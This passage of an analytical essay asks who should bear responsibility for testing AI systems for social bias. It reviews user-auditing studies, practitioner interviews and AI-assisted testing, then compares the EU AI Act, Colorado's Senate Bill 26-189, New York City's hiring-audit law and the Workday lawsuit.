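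Experience could also mislead people. Some searched for a term because they expected bias, then decided with little or no evidence that they had found it. Others accepted a bias that matched their upbringing. One participant saw no harmful bias in a "beautiful woman" being pictured with make-up, and said, "I guess that's the way my mother feels."

People also reached opposite conclusions from the same search. One participant thought every race was represented among the beautiful women, while another saw nobody "with different skin tones". They may have seen different pictures, but participants were also inconsistent about how many people from a group were enough. Finding one or two sometimes convinced them that the results were diverse and sometimes that the group was under-represented.

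Some participants thought that results were fair if they matched reality, so a page of white male professors would be fine if most professors were white men. A few then inferred reality from the results, including one who saw mostly women in a search and concluded that it must be "a predominantly women's field". A tester who reasons like this will rarely report a stereotype.

Testers also concentrate on the most familiar kinds of bias. The students who used WeAudit attached 205 labels to their reports to show which groups a problem affected, and 69% of the labels were for race or gender. The website highlighted neglected topics, which some students said had inspired them, but the imbalance remained.

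### Who sees harm in a biased result

*Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of experience in a much larger group. In an online experiment, 2,179 people in the United States each saw four pages of image search results and rated how harmful each page was on a seven-point scale. Three pages showed known cases of bias, and the fourth showed trees or flowers. The table compares the share of people from marginalised groups, such as women, who chose one of the three harmful ratings with the share of everyone else who did.

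| Participants | Doctors or professors, all men | Weddings or couples, all heterosexual | Babies or chief executives, all white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalised by gender | 69.1% | 41.6% | 74.5% |
| Not marginalised by gender | 45.2% | 23.5% | 56.0% |
| Marginalised by sexual orientation | 67.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% |
| Not marginalised by sexual orientation | 56.5% | 27.7% | 61.6% |
| Marginalised by race | 54.9% | 27.6% | 62.9% |
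| Not marginalised by race | 61.6% | 35.2% | 66.2% |

After adjusting for the other factors, people marginalised by gender had 1.6 to 1.9 times the odds of giving a higher harm rating, and people marginalised by sexual orientation had 1.3 to 1.8 times the odds. People marginalised by race were no more likely than others to see harm in the all-white pictures, and they rated the all-heterosexual ones as slightly less harmful.

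Kingsley and colleagues suggest that news coverage of discrimination may have made people of all races more sensitive to bias. That could explain why there was no racial gap for the all-white pictures, but not why the heterosexual couples got lower ratings.

People who had experienced more everyday discrimination gave higher ratings in all three cases, as did people with friends or relatives marginalised by gender or sexual orientation. A company could therefore spread the work by recruiting the second group too. Familiarity with algorithms made no significant difference.

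The researchers also conclude that awareness of social bias makes people more likely to see harm. Their figures don't clearly support this, because the estimated ratings in all three cases were higher for people who called themselves "not very aware" than for those who called themselves "very aware", although the difference was tiny for the couples. The labels may be reversed in the paper.

Giving high harm ratings does not make someone a good tester, because researchers had already found the bias and participants only had to say how bad it was. Someone who sees harm everywhere would give high ratings here but would send a company many false alarms. The pictures of trees and flowers don't help much to identify such people, because it is harder to recognise when pictures of people are *not* biased.

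Kingsley and colleagues read a sample of 108 explanations from people who had rated a biased result as not harmful. In 47, the person judged the search on technical grounds, such as whether it had returned what the user typed. In another 31, the person thought the pictures were diverse enough, often because they had considered only race. A checklist of other kinds of bias might help these people, though it could also narrow what they look for, as the examples in WeAudit seem to have done.

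### What the testers were paid

Most of this work provides little evidence about whether people would volunteer to test. DeVos and colleagues paid $20 for the interview, $5 for each diary report, up to $30, and $25 for a workshop. Kingsley and colleagues paid $12 an hour, or about $1.70 for the average session of under nine minutes. Stanford HAI's article does not mention whether the IndieLabel testers received anything. The description of the WeAudit study mentions no payment to the students, but they tested in an organised session with researchers present.

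Some people in the diary study evidently kept submitting reports after they could earn no more. The study paid at most $30, which covered six reports, but the 22 people who kept diaries submitted more than seven on average. At least 28 of the 160 reports therefore earned nothing extra. This comes closer to unpaid effort, although these people had already agreed to take part.

After their session, the students could keep using WeAudit's discussion forum for three weeks, and 17 of the 45 posted comments. Seven of the nine most frequent commenters had submitted only one or two reports during the session, and several said they enjoyed discussing other people's findings more than testing. A company that asks only for new findings may miss people who would gladly check existing ones.

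Four months later, 17 of the original 45 students answered a follow-up survey, and about half of them (eight or nine) said they had since looked for bias or other harm from AI in their daily lives. Nobody checked what they had done. Even people who find a problem may not report it. One participant in the diary study said they were "not going to go out of my way to look for people to tell".

### What makes a report usable

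A report that only calls an image generator racist gives its developer little to work with. On WeAudit's form, testers describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like if the developer fixed the problem. Developers may not adopt the suggested fix, but it often clarifies what the tester objected to. Testers can also tick a box if the problem concerns their own identity. One practitioner said this would help the company give a report more weight without collecting detailed personal data.

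Deng and colleagues showed the students' reports to 10 people who evaluate generative AI at technology companies, and all 10 found them useful. "I learned so much just from skimming through all these reports," one said. But the reports covered a system they didn't work on, so they didn't have to assign an engineer to fix anything or delay a launch.

Dozens of the reports were still hard to interpret. Some students had difficulty describing the harm without knowing who would use the pictures and for what. One picture of a male doctor may be harmless in an advertisement, for example, but a textbook that shows only male doctors is more of a problem. Several practitioners also wanted testers to rate how severe each harm was.

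Developers also need enough detail to repeat the test. In one of the diary study's workshops, participants discussed a user's report that YouTube kept recommending videos aimed at male game developers. They realised they couldn't assess the report without knowing the user's search history and whether personalised advertising was on.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, interviewed four practitioners about reports that people had written with help from AI. The practitioners wanted to know how much of the system the testers had covered, how they had produced each finding, and whether the same inputs still caused the problem after a fix. Tests that found nothing are especially important when judging bias, because five stereotyped pictures are much stronger evidence if the tester made only five pictures than if the tester made 500.

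### Whom companies recruit and whom they believe

For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2023), Deng, Shen and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies. All 12 had tried to involve users in checking AI products for bias and other harmful behaviour, so they were probably more committed to it than most people in the industry. Three did this work on their own initiative and not as part of their job.

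The practitioners turned to users mainly because their own teams had blind spots, but the way they recruited could preserve those blind spots. Six relied heavily on personal networks or existing relationships with users. One practitioner's American company had few Asian employees and struggled to find people from Japan and Korea to judge its labels for the sea between the two countries. Another practitioner tried to list every combination of identities that might matter, and said that the demographics "blew up into a billion different categories".

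All 12 practitioners paid their testers, which they found easy for fixed tasks but harder for open-ended exploration. The students who used WeAudit tried about five sets of prompts for every report they submitted, so paying by the report would leave much of the work unpaid. If testers were paid for their time instead, some might only pretend to test.

Disagreement is also harder to handle in bias testing than in ordinary online piecework, where a company can often accept the majority's answer. If 38 testers find a sentence harmless and one finds it offensive, that person may be the only one who recognises the insult. One practitioner thought a few reports of harm might matter more than a hundred favourable ones.

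Taking a lone objector seriously makes sense when only some people have the relevant knowledge, but the objector can also be mistaken. The company therefore needs to ask for reasons, which a vote doesn't record. When the WeAudit team had 84 online workers check the students' reports, an average of 80% said they could understand why the student saw harm. For a few reports, most of the workers could not, although everyone on the research team could. The researchers suspect that few of the workers belonged to the same social groups as the students who wrote those reports.

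Other disagreements are about values, and more testing won't settle them. Some IndieLabel testers objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others objected to any use of it. The developer has to choose between these views, and Lam wants developers to make that choice explicitly.

### What stops companies acting

Even a clear report may not persuade a manager. All 12 practitioners interviewed by Deng and colleagues said they needed clear numbers to show leaders and colleagues. A product manager told one practitioner, who could offer only "a complex story", that this was "distracting and counterproductive". But another practitioner had found that users' bad experiences "work way better than numbers" for motivating business owners. A report that includes both numbers and users' experiences would probably have the best chance.

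The demand for numbers is hardest to meet for small or neglected groups. A language technology practitioner described a "vicious cycle" in which data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before approving studies with a new community, but that evidence didn't exist because the company had never counted those people as users.

Eight of the practitioners said companies prioritize some users' complaints over others'. One admitted that the business team would have to put a large group of researchers at a major institution ahead of a single user from a community college. Another said business teams sometimes ignored reports from people outside the product's target audience.

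Six worried about bad publicity. One had invited users to test a model, and the users posted the worst results on social media instead of reporting them to the company. Another thought user reports would be extremely useful "if it only goes to us". But publicity may be the testers' only leverage. A participant in one of the diary study's workshops wanted to send the group's findings to a news agency, because developers might ignore a problem that made them money.

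Some practitioners who read the WeAudit reports also considered publicity. They proposed starting with the problems that had most surprised other users, and one explained that surprise shows how people would react if someone posted the result on Twitter. This approach would favour striking pictures over a small but harmful gap in a hiring tool's results. It could also give lower priority to stereotypes so familiar that they no longer surprise anyone.

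Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from computer security, in which the person who finds a flaw gives the company a set period to repair it before making it public. This seems a reasonable compromise, but a social bias is usually harder to confirm than a security flaw, and the company and the tester might disagree about whether a fix had worked.

Companies sometimes act on feedback. One practitioner's team was building a system to predict who might donate to a client, using a database "full of rich white people". Conversations with donors from minority backgrounds led the team to change how it framed the problem and developed its models. This is the practitioner's own account, and none of these studies followed a user's report through to a corrected product.

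### What automation leaves for people to do

Software can already do much of the repetitive work of testing. The hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues compared far more pairs of candidates than a group of volunteers could enter by hand. Researchers who can get access to a system have little reason to ask the public to collect and count outputs in search of a two-point gap.

People still had to choose the groups and names in that experiment, but AI can also help plan tests. *Bita* (Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) presents a chatbot for professional software testers. The tester describes a system, and Bita suggests who might fare badly, identifies gaps in the test plan and drafts instructions for exploring them. For a sign language translator, it pointed out that the plan left out older signers and differences in signing speed.

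Unlike BiasTestGPT, Bita doesn't run the tests itself. Johnson and colleagues tried Bita on only two systems, in simulated scenarios, and didn't compare its suggestions with those of human testers, so we don't know what it missed. AI may also be a poor guide to groups it has little information about, such as the Native American applicants whom models often failed to recognise in Keita and colleagues' résumé study.

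The experiment by Park and colleagues gives a better idea of what AI adds. They had 71 people test a shopping chatbot with and without AI helpers, which suggested what to type, flagged possible failures and drafted the report. With this help, the average share of attempts that made the chatbot fail rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each person explored a wider range of approaches. Bias was one of eight kinds of failure, so the improvement for bias alone may have been larger or smaller.

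The helpers ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off, and current models would probably do better. But the experiment never had AI test the chatbot alone, so it can't show whether the people were necessary or how well AI finds bias without them.

Automation could make testing faster and less unpleasant. People who dislike typing in stereotypes might mind testing less if an AI system wrote the prompts.

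People who test with an AI's help may stop judging for themselves. Testers in the experiment often accepted the AI's verdicts and draft reports with little change. The AI helpers and the chatbot being tested both ran on Gemini 2.5, so the helpers may have missed stereotypes that the chatbot was prone to produce. If a company recruits people for their experience of discrimination and they then approve whatever the AI has written, it gains little from asking them. Asking testers for their own verdict before showing them the AI's would take a little longer, but it would show how often the two disagree.

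## How laws and contracts divide the work of preventing bias

The European Union's AI Act, Colorado's new law on automated decisions and New York City's law on hiring tools put duties on developers and deployers, which fits what people tend to say in surveys. None of these laws requires people who use a chatbot privately to test it for bias. The laws divide the work very differently, though, and as of early December 2026, only New York's duties for hiring tools had started.

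| Law | Start of duties for hiring tools | Developer must | Deployer must |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 December 2027 | examine its data for bias and test the system | monitor the system and have trained people oversee it |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | give deployers information about the tool | tell applicants about the tool and offer human review |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | 2023 | do nothing | obtain an independent bias audit every year |

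### What the EU will require of developers and deployers

The AI Act's main rules on bias cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI for screening job applicants, grading students and deciding who gets credit. The developer of such a system must examine its training and testing data for possible biases and take steps to prevent or reduce them. *Article 10 Data and Data Governance* also requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible.

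Developers must also test the system itself before selling it, using measures and thresholds they set in advance. The Act doesn't specify a maximum gap between groups or require matched applications like those Gao and colleagues used. For hiring tools, developers can certify their own compliance without an outside auditor.

The deployer must follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system performs and report risks to the developer. It must also appoint trained people with enough authority to oversee the system. Some deployers must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it. This duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or price life and health insurance. A city government would need this assessment for a hiring tool, but an ordinary private employer would not.

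Testing for racial bias requires some information about people's race, which EU data protection law normally restricts. The AI Act originally let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that deployers now have this permission too. An employer can use such data to check how its hiring tool treats applicants of different races, but the permission doesn't require it to.

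The same amendment delayed the high-risk rules. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the rules for uses such as hiring had been due to start in August 2026, so job applicants will wait 16 months longer for them. A tool already on the market when its rules start will generally be covered only if its design changes significantly.

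### Private users and affected people in the EU

The AI Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A self-employed recruiter who uses a chatbot to rank applicants is therefore a deployer, while someone who asks it for a bedtime story about a nurse is not. If the recruiter is an employee, the deployer is normally the employer.

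The recruiter might even take on the developer's duties. Under the Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its developer. Lawyers may disagree about whether typing résumés into a chatbot changes its purpose in this way, but a company that builds its own screening tool on top of a chatbot will probably have to test that tool.

Private users are exempt for good reasons. They usually have no power over the people in a chatbot's stories, they can't retrain the model, and a regulator could hardly check whether millions of them had run a test. But because they are exempt, the Act can't make up for a developer's failure to test by requiring them to do it.

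Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a national regulator, even if they never used the system. A person harmed by an important decision made with a high-risk system can also ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision. This right to an explanation will probably matter little until the high-risk rules take effect. Even then, an explanation of one rejection won't show how the tool treated other applicants, so it could be truthful and still leave the bias hidden.

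Most chatbot stories fall outside the high-risk rules. The Act therefore concentrates on bias that ordinary users can almost never detect, and mostly leaves the stereotypes they can see to developers' judgement. That is a sensible priority, because losing a job usually does more harm than reading a stereotyped story.

### Colorado's move from prevention to liability

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The old law would have required companies to take steps to prevent discrimination by AI. *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the new law drops that duty. The new law also doesn't require anyone to test for bias.

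Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a developer to tell deployers what its tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, what its known limitations are and how people should monitor it. Because this covers only known limitations, a developer that has never compared the tool's results for men and women may have no gender bias to report.

Deployers must tell applicants that they use such a tool. If they reject someone, they have 30 days to describe the tool's role and explain how to request more information, including the tool's name and developer. The applicant can also correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human review, which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

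These notices would help people like Derek Mobley, who sued Workday, find out which tool an employer used. Applicants who know the tool's name could at least find one another and pool their results.

The law also determines who pays when an applicant wins a discrimination case. A court divides the fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed. The developer is liable under this rule only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. If a vendor sells a tool for ranking résumés and an employer uses it to decide whom to dismiss, the employer alone will probably be liable.

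Suppose an applicant wins $100,000 and the court puts 70% of the fault on the vendor and 30% on the employer. If each pays only its own share and the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant receives $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the applicant could collect the full $100,000 from the employer. Colorado's law doesn't change the existing rules on this. Nguyen and colleagues, who ran the mock-juror experiment, propose joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect victims better, but a careless employer could have to pay for its vendor's mistakes as well as its own.

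Businesses often use contracts to decide in advance who will bear a loss. For example, a vendor might make employers promise to cover any damages the vendor has to pay. Colorado's law voids such a promise if the damages result from the vendor's own part in the discrimination. It also voids a vendor's promise to cover damages that result from an employer's own part. Both companies can still buy insurance.

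Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that these liability rules may lead companies to keep the safeguards that the state no longer requires. Whether they do depends on how likely they are to lose in court. If a thorough test costs an employer $100,000 and losing a lawsuit would cost $5 million, testing saves the employer money on average only if it lowers the chance of losing by more than two percentage points. Rejected applicants rarely learn enough to sue, so some employers may decide not to test.

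Public enforcement is unlikely to change that calculation much. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties to provide information and human review, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work for the first fiscal year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

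The start date is also uncertain because a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The federal government has opposed laws like Colorado's, and a December 2025 executive order criticised state laws on algorithmic discrimination (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). Other states are still adding rules. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

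### New York City's audits

In the Leadership Conference's survey, three-quarters of Americans supported making companies prove that their AI doesn't discriminate. New York City comes closest to requiring this. An employer there that relies heavily on an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor check it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants before using it.

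The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 15% of men and 10% of women, the ratio for women is 0.10 ÷ 0.15, or about 0.67. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but an employer in New York can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. Doing so may make a lawsuit more likely.

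The ratio can also miss bias or suggest it where there is none, because it doesn't compare equally qualified people. Small gaps barely change the ratio. If a tool advanced 50% of White-named candidates and 47.88% of Black-named ones, the same 2.12-point gap that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo, the ratio would be 0.96. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so they wouldn't address two of the main claims in the Workday case.

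Few employers seem to have published audits. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Some of the other employers may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have decided that theirs had too little influence for the law to apply. An outsider can't tell these employers from those that ignored the law.

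Mills reports that the city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day. But a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found weak enforcement. The responsible city agency had received only two complaints in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

Few applicants could have known whether a tool had treated them unfairly, so two complaints in a city of more than eight million people don't mean that nearly all applicants were satisfied. An agency that waits for complaints will therefore miss most violations. It could instead require employers to register their tools and audits, and check the list without help from applicants.

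### What the Workday case could settle

Mobley's lawsuit relies mainly on older laws against discrimination, not on a law about AI. Those laws usually apply to employers, but Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that rejected him. The judge rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be an "agent" of its customers, since they had plausibly delegated to it some of their usual work of rejecting and advancing candidates, as Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains.

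If the plaintiffs win on that basis, a vendor could be liable for discrimination even if the employer made the final decision and no law required the vendor to test. Other vendors would have a strong financial reason to test their tools. If Workday wins because employers made the decisions, vendors would have less reason to test, and employers would have more reason to demand proof that a tool is fair.

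Much of the case concerns disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than others without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it. This matters for AI because a hiring tool has no intentions for the plaintiffs to prove. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, but the judge let the claim continue.

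The federal government has become less willing to bring such cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, supported Mobley earlier in the lawsuit. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to stop relying on disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Applicants can still sue on that basis, but they have to find the lawyers, money and evidence themselves.

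In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a group. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) says the group could include millions of people. Workday puts the number of applications rejected over the relevant period at 1.1 billion. More than 15,000 people have joined, which would be about 1.5% of those eligible even if only a million were. That is far below the share of people in RAND's experiment who said they would probably join such a lawsuit. But many eligible people may never have heard about the case or known they had applied through Workday.

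Workday asked the judge in November 2026 to break up the group, arguing that for most of these people there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it (Bot Mutiny). The judge will hear the motion on 9 March 2027. If Workday succeeds, applicants would have to sue one by one. Few could afford to, and a pattern across thousands of decisions would be much harder to prove.

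### What chatbot companies ask of their users

Chatbot companies use their terms of service to make users responsible for what they do with an output. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individuals required users to check that an output was accurate and suitable before relying on it or sharing it. The terms also banned people from using an output about someone to make an important decision about that person, such as whether to hire them. Users had to accept that some outputs might be offensive. OpenAI limited its liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid in the past year, whichever was higher.

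Google's policy on generative AI, also from December 2024, banned automated decisions that could seriously harm someone's rights in areas such as employment, unless a human supervised them. Anthropic's September 2025 policy required a qualified professional to review AI advice or decisions in areas such as hiring when a product served consumers. Companies revise these documents often, but they did not ask ordinary users to test for bias in any of these versions.

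It is reasonable to ask users to check an output before using it. A teacher who makes a worksheet with a chatbot can notice that all the engineers are men and change some of them. But this corrects only one worksheet, and the chatbot will produce the same stereotype for the next teacher. Human supervision of hiring decisions has a similar weakness, because a recruiter who reviews applications one at a time is unlikely to notice a gap of two percentage points.

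Terms of service can also affect a company's legal duties. Colorado's law exempts some chatbots that answer questions or generate content for consumers. To qualify, a chatbot must have a use policy that bans using it for decisions about things like jobs and loans, and nobody may market or configure it for those decisions. An employer that ignores the ban and screens applicants with the chatbot could still be liable for discrimination. The developer probably would not be, since it didn't intend or agree to that use.

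This is fair to a developer that enforces its ban. But the exemption requires only that the policy exist, so a developer could qualify while making little effort to find out how many recruiters break the rule. Legislators could fix this by exempting only developers that take reasonable steps to detect and stop banned uses.

### Four ways to assign the testing

Lawmakers could make the developer do all the testing, leave it to the deployer, divide it between them according to what each controls, or rely on users to find and report bias.

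| Who is responsible | Who pays | Who has access | What happens if nobody tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | The developer, which may raise its prices | It can run any test on the model but may not see real applicants' results | Every customer may get the same bias |
| Deployer alone | Each deployer | It sees its own applicants' results but can't examine the model | Bias harms that deployer's applicants, and the developer may never hear about it |
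| Both, each for what it controls | Both | Together they have nearly everything they need | Each has failed in its own duty, if the law spells the duties out |
| Users | Users, with their time | They can test a chatbot but hardly ever a hiring tool | Nobody has broken a rule, and the bias continues |

Public opinion most favors making developers responsible. Companies that develop AI topped Verasight's list for AI safety, and seven of the eight BiasTestGPT volunteers put the duty on developers. This is also the most efficient arrangement for problems in the model itself, since one company can test once and correct the tool for everyone. It would be wasteful for each of Workday's thousands of customers to repeat the same test.

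But developers don't control everything that causes bias. An employer can configure a fair tool in an unfair way. A developer also may not understand every setting in which people use its product, as *Sharing Accountability of Versatile AI Systems* (Lee, Kwon and Cha, 2024) argues about AI that serves many industries. And a developer that has to pay for testing, and loses sales if it finds a problem, has a reason not to look very hard.

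Deployers have information that developers lack about who was hired and rejected, but most deployers are too small to learn much from it. An employer that receives 100 applications a year from men and 100 from women would need almost seven years to collect the 690 applications per group needed to tell a 15% success rate from a 10% one. By then, the vendor would probably have changed the tool several times.

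Each such employer has too little data on its own, but twenty could collect enough in about four months if they used the tool in the same way and pooled their results. The vendor is well placed to organise this, but under Workday's contract the applicant records belong to the customer, so the vendor can't combine them without permission. A contract could give that permission for bias testing, with safeguards for applicants' privacy.

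Assigning each party the parts of the work it controls avoids many of these problems. Lee and colleagues propose dividing accountability between developers and practitioners according to their capabilities. For a hiring tool, the developer could run matched tests before release and after every major update. The employer could test its own settings, record the results for each group and send those records to the developer. This division also fits the views of participants in Lima and colleagues' hiring study, who rated the developer's and the employer's duties almost equally.

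Splitting the work between two parties lets each say that testing was the other's job. A rule that both are "responsible for fairness" would make this worse. To prevent this, the law has to name the tests each party must run and require proof of them. Neither Colorado's law nor the EU's does this in much detail.

Users don't charge for reporting bias, and they can be very good at noticing what professionals have missed, as they were with Twitter's image cropping. No other arrangement draws on so many languages and backgrounds. But people often fail to do what they intend, and even determined users can rarely test a hiring tool. The small number of complaints in New York suggests that a city would learn little if it depended on them. User reports can add to a company's own testing, but companies can't count on getting them.

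Of the four, dividing responsibility by control seems best for hiring tools, provided that the duties are specific. When one company both builds and runs a chatbot, it has no one to divide responsibility with, so it should test for bias itself and give users an easy way to report any it missed.

### Paying testers and auditors

Companies and governments can pay ordinary people for their knowledge instead of relying on volunteers. At $20 an hour, 1,000 half-hour testing sessions would cost $10,000 in wages. Recruiting testers, checking their reports and fixing the problems they find would cost far more, but a large AI company could easily afford it.

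A company that pays testers can also recruit from the groups its staff know least about, instead of relying on whoever volunteers. It can treat testing as work and give testers the right to stop, along with some support if they spend hours reading insults about themselves. It should probably pay testers for their time instead of their findings, and check a sample of the results in case some put in little effort.

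Paid testers still depend on the company to act on their findings. An independent auditor can make those findings harder to ignore, especially if it publishes them. The auditor could pay lay testers to decide which groups and situations to examine, then use software to run thousands of matched inputs.

Auditors need independence as well as access. New York's rules bar anyone who helped develop or use a tool from auditing it, but the company that pays the auditor still wants a good result and may not rehire one that finds too many problems. To avoid this, a regulator could choose the auditor and charge the developer or deployer for the work. To do this well, the regulator would need more expert staff than the equivalent of 0.4 of an employee.

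This would raise the price of AI products somewhat. The cost would be hardest on small developers, because a test costs about the same whether a tool has ten customers or 10,000. Regulators could limit the burden by requiring full audits only for tools that influence decisions about things like jobs, housing and credit. The developer's own tests and a panel of paid testers would probably be enough for a story-writing chatbot.

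### When individuals should share the responsibility

The case for individual responsibility is strongest for professionals who act on an AI system's output. A recruiter may use it to reject an applicant, or a doctor to send a patient home. They are paid for their judgement, and the applicant or patient can't check the system. If a recruiter notices that a tool keeps marking down women who have taken maternity leave, it would be wrong to keep accepting its rankings on the grounds that testing is the vendor's job.

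Colorado's law gives a good idea of what such a professional would need. A person who reviews a decision must have training, the authority to overrule it, and enough information to understand the tool's output. They must look at the original evidence, such as the résumé, and not accept the tool's answer by default. The law rightly makes the deployer responsible for arranging this, because even a conscientious recruiter can't do it with 400 applications to read by Friday.

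Without those conditions, individual responsibility can protect the company instead of the applicant. Nguyen and colleagues mention the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for how blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the machine. An employer could give a recruiter no time to question any rankings, then blame the recruiter for approving biased ones. A fair rule would hold professionals responsible for warning signs they noticed or should have noticed, and leave the search for hidden patterns to organisations that have the data.

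Private users can have responsibilities too. Someone who publishes a chatbot's story has some responsibility for its content, just as they would if they had written it. If a user happens to see serious bias and can report it in a minute, it seems reasonable to expect them to, since the report might spare other people harm. This moral expectation is much less demanding than a duty to look for bias, and the law has little reason to enforce it.
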